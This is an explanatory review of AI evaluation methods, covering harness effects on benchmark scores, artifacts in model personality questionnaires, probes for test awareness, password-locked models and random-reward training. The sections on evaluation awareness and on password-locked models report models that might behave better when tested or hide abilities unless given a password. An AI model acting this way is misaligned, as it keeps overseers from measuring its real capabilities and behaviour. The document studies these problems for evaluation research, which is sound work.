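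*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with an adapted setup and 70.3 percent on the standard one. Comparing models across setups can therefore be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness.

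The adapter gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning and contains no information about the rules, so that headline goes too far if it means that the harness solved the games. GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, also had its reasoning kept and its history summarised, and scored only 38.3 percent, though on different games. These features alone are not enough to score near 100 percent. The adapter mostly let Astra use an ability that the standard harness had obstructed.

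A setup adds ability when it supplies information or does work that we then credit to the model. A harness with a built-in maze solver would do this. A harness that lets the model write and run its own code is less clear-cut. ARC Prize also tested Astra in this kind of harness, and it wrote a separate set of tools for each game, including a maze solver. Astra needed skill to write the solver, but the solver then did some of the work, and the people in ARC Prize's comparison had no such tools. ARC Prize therefore treats this result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

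Strands Agents reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with its harness, compared with a listed score of 30.16 percent. To test how much of the difference comes from the harness, researchers could run the harness with a much weaker model and with a program that chooses moves at random. If either also scored near 100 percent, the harness would be solving the games. If both failed, the result would depend on something Opus 5 can do, though perhaps only with the harness's help.

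Testing every model in the same setup removes differences in tools and memory, but the setup may still suit some models better than others. For example, OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a setup that discards it may put them at a disadvantage. Testing every model in several setups would show whether their ranking depends on the setup. Fine-tuning before a test needs separate controls because it changes the model itself.

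### Personality questionnaires

Researchers have also given language models questionnaires written for people. Many of these measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists arrived at the five partly through factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that explain which answers go together. In a simple version, the answer to item i is

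answer = aᵢ + λᵢ × trait + noise

where aᵢ is a baseline and λᵢ measures how strongly the item reflects the trait. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI needs its own tests, explains that scores from two groups are comparable only if the items work the same way in both. This property is called measurement invariance. Its strong form requires the same baselines, the same λᵢ and the same noise, while a weaker form requires only the same λᵢ. In the paper's example, a personality test lacked this property when given to language models.

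Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, cite other studies in which the factors behind models' answers differed from those found in people. Their own experiments suggest that one reason is a response habit, such as choosing high numbers whatever the item says. Agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates neuroticism, while agreeing with the reversed item "I keep my cool" indicates the opposite. A real trait should therefore push the two answers in opposite directions, whereas a habit of choosing high numbers pushes both up.

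Let F be the average answer to ordinary items, R the average answer to reversed items, and m the midpoint of the scale. Meyer and colleagues estimate:

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model answers 4 to every item on a scale from 1 to 5. A questionnaire with only ordinary items would give it a neuroticism score of 4. With both ordinary and reverse-scored items, its trait estimate is 3, which is neutral, and its bias is 1.

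Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Across people, F and R were negatively correlated for all five traits (−0.69 to −0.82), as expected if the answers reflect real traits. Across models, the correlations were positive (+0.61 to +0.81). They calculate that bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people.

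Across 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, models' answers were highly consistent, and so could look reliable, when nearly all the items pointed the same way, but consistency fell to around zero when half the items were reversed. This pattern persisted when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, and whether or not the model could see earlier questions. Reversing the options on every item leaves a uniform bias in place, so it is a weaker check than reversing the content of half the items.

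These percentages describe differences between models, not whether any one model has a stable trait. If training had made all 56 models equally agreeable, agreeableness couldn't explain how their answers differed, and bias would account for most of the differences. That doesn't seem to be the main explanation here, since the models' trait estimates clustered near the neutral midpoint. But half of the models had at most about 7.5 billion parameters, and the ten proprietary models had less bias on average, though still more than people. The results are strong evidence against taking these profiles at face value, but the evidence is weaker for the most capable models.

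### Probes for whether a model knows it is being tested

A model that recognises tests might behave better during them than in ordinary use. To look for this recognition, researchers train probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions, unlike most user requests, often have a fixed format, such as four lettered options.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from purpose using Llama-3.1-8B. Devbunova trained one probe only on benchmark questions and casual user requests of similar length. The training data for a second probe also included casual lines from a dialogue benchmark and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

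| Prompts | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Casual lines from a benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Casual user requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The first probe had learned the format. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was not relying on tone.

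Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the difference between testing and ordinary use. The experiment doesn't establish this, because all the user requests came from one collection, ShareGPT, and the test prompts came from others. A probe could succeed by detecting ShareGPT's typical topics. The perfect score on casual benchmark lines makes this more likely, since the first line of an everyday dialogue gives little sign that it belongs to a test. Testing the probe on collections left out of its training would be a better check.

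Another approach keeps the task the same and changes only the words around it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, with one prompt in each pair framed as a test and the other as ordinary use. Matching the prompts removes many confounds, but the researcher still has to choose how to announce a test.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a probe's results depend on the prompts used to build it. Noël put identical tasks inside six test framings and six ordinary framings. For each of the 36 pairings of a test framing with an ordinary one, Noël computed a probe direction from the difference in average activations. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for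 21 pairings and negative for 15. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of tests, and both results fall within this range.

Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but the slopes were similar when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test items. Two more model families also showed both positive and negative correlations. Differences between the Qwen models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variation in scores. More test items would barely help, because the wording changed which model scored highest. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine framings, if the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

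The data used to score these probes also had a confound. A classifier that used only word counts separated the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël took the pairs behind one published set of directions and randomly reversed the difference within each pair before averaging, so the resulting directions had no consistent meaning. They still reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores. One reason is that the score uses the best layer and counts separation of either sign, so even a meaningless direction scores above zero.

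Models may still be able to recognise tests. Devbunova cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models, asked directly, distinguished test transcripts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.83, though they could also have used format to do so. Interventions give better evidence about whether awareness affects behaviour. Devbunova also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently during tests and found a direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour. Because they had trained the model to behave this way, their result shows that the method can find such a direction, but not that ordinary models have one.

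## Whether training elicits a capability or teaches it

A low test score may only mean that the evaluator didn't find the right prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) cites an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities therefore fine-tune the model on the task as well as prompting it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists both as common ways to bring out an ability.

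The training run is then the readout, and it can supply the answer. Training elicits a capability if the model already had it, and teaches it if the training data supplied it. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same distinction for prompts. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator may reveal that it knows French, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary supplies the knowledge, as can a training set that includes one.

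The difference matters for safety because someone with a few examples and little computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous ability a model already has, whereas teaching the model a new one takes more data.

### Counting the bits that training adds

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model learns from its training data. They start from an online code, in which the model encodes each label before training on it. For n examples, they calculate:

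code length = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ)

excess description length = code length − n × final test loss

Here pᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the first i − 1 examples, and the final test loss is the average number of bits that the fully trained model needs for a new label. The difference is the number of extra bits needed because the model started out untrained. Whitney and colleagues' surplus description length instead subtracts the lowest loss any model could reach, which researchers usually don't know.

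The code length leaves out information already in the model before training. This omission is the purpose of the measure here, because the pretrained model is the target, though it is a flaw when a pretrained model serves as a probe.

Suppose two models each train on 100 yes-or-no questions. The table gives invented costs in bits per label, then the totals.

| Labels | Model that had the ability | Model that lacked it |
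|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2–10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 11–50 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 51–100 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Code length | 11.8 | 62 |
| 100 × final test loss of 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Excess description length | 1.8 | 52 |

The second model reaches the same final loss after more passes through the data. Both models start by guessing and end up giving the correct answer a probability of about 93 percent, so they have the same score as each other both before and after training.

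Random yes-or-no labels give a value near zero. The model's loss is about one bit per label during training and still one bit per new label afterwards, so for 100 labels the excess is 100 − 100 = 0. If the model memorises the training labels and becomes overconfident about new ones, its test loss rises above one bit per label and the value becomes negative.

This control works like a permutation test, and both models in the table would pass it. If each word had a fixed label, as in a control task, and the test used the same words, the excess description length could be high even though all of it came from the training data.

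### One example, a short rule and a fixed format

A single example can unlock a skill by indicating which of a model's existing skills to use. Suppose a model can add, subtract, multiply and divide, but has never seen the symbol ∘. Its first training example is 6 ∘ 3 = 18. If the model assigns equal probability to the four operations, encoding the answer takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After training on this example, the model treats ∘ as multiplication, and encoding the answers to new problems takes almost no bits. Those 2 bits raise its accuracy from 25 to 100 percent without teaching it anything about how to multiply. A model that couldn't multiply would continue to need extra bits for each new answer.

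A low excess description length doesn't prove elicitation, however, because teaching a model a short new rule, such as answering by length, can also produce a low value. The training method also matters, since a model trained with too low a learning rate may need many examples to express an ability it already has. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the training method fixed when comparing models or tasks.

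Learning the answer format can also look like gaining a capability. Suppose the expected answer has ten tokens of standard wording and one token with the solution. At first, each wording token adds 2 bits to the loss and the solution token adds 4. After a few examples the wording adds nothing, so the loss falls from 24 bits to 4, although the model is no better at finding the solution. Accuracy may also jump if the grader accepts only that wording. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

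Grading code can determine how much a model's score depends on the format of its answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of how much format contributes to gains from reinforcement learning, describes a fallback in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math. If the correct answer is a letter from A to E and the code hasn't extracted such a letter, it looks for one in the text. A grader without this step could mark the same response wrong, and the model's score could then rise after training only because it learned where to put the letter.

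### Measurements of elicitation and teaching

The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, applied this measure to several model families and to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It found that reaching comparable performance takes orders of magnitude less information when training elicits a capability than when it teaches one. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its best performance.

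Donoway and colleagues summarise more of these results, from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

| Measurement | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Excess description length per token, as the dataset grows | Falls throughout | Rises at first |
| Bits per trained parameter beyond which small updates do worse than full fine-tuning | About 0.01–0.1 | More than 1 |

The second row covers methods that train only a small set of parameters. With 10,000 trained parameters, such a method would start to perform worse than full fine-tuning at roughly 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation, but only above 10,000 bits for teaching. Donoway and colleagues consider the reason for these thresholds an open question.

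These comparisons would be circular if the only evidence that a model already had an ability were how few bits it needed. The researchers avoided this by first teaching models a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then fine-tuning them on the target task. Teaching the skill first reduced the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the task's pattern from teaching to elicitation. Because the researchers controlled whether the models had the skill, this is the best evidence that the measure tracks prior ability.

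Another way to limit how much training can teach is to train very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text, which leaves little room for a new skill. Closing 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, which is weaker evidence of elicitation because 10,000 parameters can store a hundred times as much as 100.

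### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can check whether a few examples recover an ability only if they know the model has it. Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models, which do a task well if the prompt contains a password and otherwise perform like a much weaker model. The score with the password measures how much ability there is to recover. They then fine-tuned the models without the password.

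A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it took a few hundred examples. A label that picks one of four options usually carries at most 2 bits, whereas a worked solution gives the model much more information.

Training on demonstrations from one category of maths problems also recovered performance on the others, and demonstrations from either code or maths generally helped with both. This is good evidence of elicitation, because solutions to coding problems don't contain the methods for solving maths problems.

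As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the weak model, which should not teach them to do better. Correctness still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so some of the recovery may come from training on almost anything, though good demonstrations had a much larger effect.

Fine-tuning sometimes recovered only part of the hidden ability. When trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, which made many mistakes, the models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their performance with the password, however many demonstrations they received. Rewarding correct answers without demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance on code. This method did much worse on maths when the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were hardly any correct solutions to reward. In *The Elicitation Game*, a later study of models with hidden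 abilities, fine-tuning was the only method that recovered the ability on a coding task.

These experiments measure how often fine-tuning misses an existing ability, but not how often it creates a new one. Researchers could estimate the second rate by fine-tuning the weak model on the same demonstrations. If one worked solution didn't improve the weak model, that solution probably didn't teach the locked model the ability either. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to recover, because most of their models were trained specifically to do the task well with the password.

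### Rewards that carry no information

Reinforcement learning can train a model without showing it any correct answers. The model writes several responses to each question, a checker gives each a reward r, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. A common method, GRPO, weights each response by

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where the average and standard deviation are over the responses to one question. Four responses with rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0 get advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If coin flips decide the rewards, the advantages have nothing to do with which responses are correct.

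Random rewards are the counterpart of random labels, except that they reinforce some of the model's own responses, which may be right, while random labels train it towards mostly wrong answers. Any consistent gain under random rewards must come from something other than the reward, such as the model's existing abilities, its memory of the answers, or the prompt.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the subject, Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that training with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

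Shao and colleagues suggested that the gain comes from clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can change a response's probability. They argued that clipping favours responses the model was already likely to produce, such as reasoning written as code. If so, a benchmark gain from reinforcement learning could mostly reflect behaviour the model already had before that training.

### Were the test problems already familiar?

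Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and let them continue. The table shows the percentage of problems each model completed word for word and the percentage it answered correctly without seeing the rest.

| Benchmark | Result | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
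|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Completed exactly | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| MATH-500 | Answered correctly | 53.6 | 2.4 |
| LiveMathBench (newer) | Completed exactly | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (newer) | Answered correctly | 2.0 | 1.0 |

This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500. To test whether random rewards also help with unfamiliar problems, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems at random. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on these. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

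They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from memorised problems rather than strong mathematical ability. The comparison doesn't fully separate these explanations, because the new problems also require different skills from those in MATH-500. They are long calculations with fractions and powers, and one published example has the answer 8586.00036544592. New problems written in the style of MATH-500 would make a closer comparison.

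Format also accounts for part of the gain. Qwen's base models scored much lower on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gains from training were largely a return to the accuracy it already had without the template. An evaluator who had measured only the template score before training would have mistaken this recovery for better reasoning.

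*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination by noting that its training datasets aren't among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weaker evidence than the completion test, because general web text can also contain copies of the problems. The paper's results on other models are a better argument. *Checking the Checkers* reports that some models outside the Qwen family also gained from random rewards, and that the bias from clipping seems too small to explain the gains. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

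### Random rewards as a probe

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses training with random rewards as a probe. An ordinary probe may learn the task from its labels, but random rewards provide no labels to learn from. Mao and colleagues prove that if each reward is an independent coin flip, and nothing else in the training depends on correctness, then replacing the answer key with any other would leave the training run unchanged. How much a model improves under such rewards might therefore indicate an ability it has but doesn't yet use.

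One experiment used saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, and synthetic school arithmetic problems whose answers the model was unlikely to have memorised. Each training run lasted 500 steps. The checkpoint from 34 billion tokens into pretraining gained 0.4 points of accuracy on average with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining, at 3,896 billion tokens, started at 2.5 percent accuracy and gained 79.5 points with correct rewards, but only 4.3 with random ones.

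The next stage of training used more carefully selected data. At a checkpoint only 5 billion tokens into this stage, training with random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5 percent. Four of the eight runs reached between 59 and 77.5 percent. But the effect was unstable across twelve checkpoints from this stage, with the average change ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding 10 points at only three.

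One possible explanation is that a more accurate model writes fewer wrong responses that random rewards could reinforce. To test this, Mao and colleagues took the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and the one from 5 billion tokens later, and trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. The table gives accuracy in percent and mean gains in points over 16 runs.

| Source of responses | Model trained | Start | Best final score | Mean gain |
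|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of responses, so the difference must come from the model. But the best scores are a poor guide to the size of that difference. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, and the other 15 gained about 0.4 on average. The last row is more convincing, because even without its best run the average gain is about 12 points.

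Another experiment replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The model can't have learned arithmetic from questions that contained none. But the prompt also included instructions to show reasoning and put the final number on a marked line, so some of the gain may come from following the expected format more reliably. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce its existing solutions more consistently. Checking the starting model's responses for a correct number anywhere in the text would help separate these explanations.

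Reporting the best of 32 runs also uses the correct answers, because researchers need them to pick that run. The proof covers training that never uses correctness, so it doesn't cover this selection. The choice can supply up to log₂ 32 = 5 bits, more than was needed to identify the meaning of the symbol in the arithmetic model above. Reporting the average over all runs avoids this problem.

A small gain from random rewards is also only weak evidence that an ability is absent. At the end of pretraining, OLMo-2 barely responded to random rewards but improved greatly with correct ones. The correct rewards may have taught it arithmetic, or they may have made correct solutions that it already produced on rare occasions common.

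### An ability reached once in a million tries

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. They propose that training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours already within this support more likely, and creates one if it extends the support.

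They describe elicitation as reweighting. If p₀ is the original probability of a response and R its reward, the ideal result of training is

new probability = p₀ × e^(R/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a smaller β lets training move further from the original model. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million tries, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. To make success as likely as failure, e^(1/β) must be about a million, so β must be about 0.07. The formula can thus turn even a very rare success into a common one. But actual training has to find the success before it can reward it.

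| Responses sampled | Chance of at least one success, percent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 9.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 63 |
| 3,000,000 | 95 |

Training that makes the solution common would count as creating a capability if the budget is 1,000 responses, because the solution is then practically out of reach, but as elicitation if the budget is three million. Li and Liu accept that the boundary depends on the budget and don't offer a single way to measure it. For safety, it can be right to ask what a model can produce within a given budget, since someone who can sample three million answers and check them easily doesn't need the model to be reliable.

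The definition works less well for deciding whether the model already had a skill. A model that writes six random digits will solve about one in a million problems with six-digit answers, even though it can't calculate. Training that made a lucky answer more likely would count as reweighting, but the solution would have come from the reward.

Excess description length can help distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching it. If a model gives the correct answer a one-in-a-million probability, a demonstration of that answer takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, to encode. If the model can then solve new problems of the same kind, the total stays near 20 bits, and the demonstration probably elicited a skill the model already had. If the number of bits per example falls only after thousands of examples, the model probably learned the skill from the data. If each new problem still takes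 20 bits at the end of training, the excess is zero, as with random labels, and the model has learned at most the individual answers it was shown.
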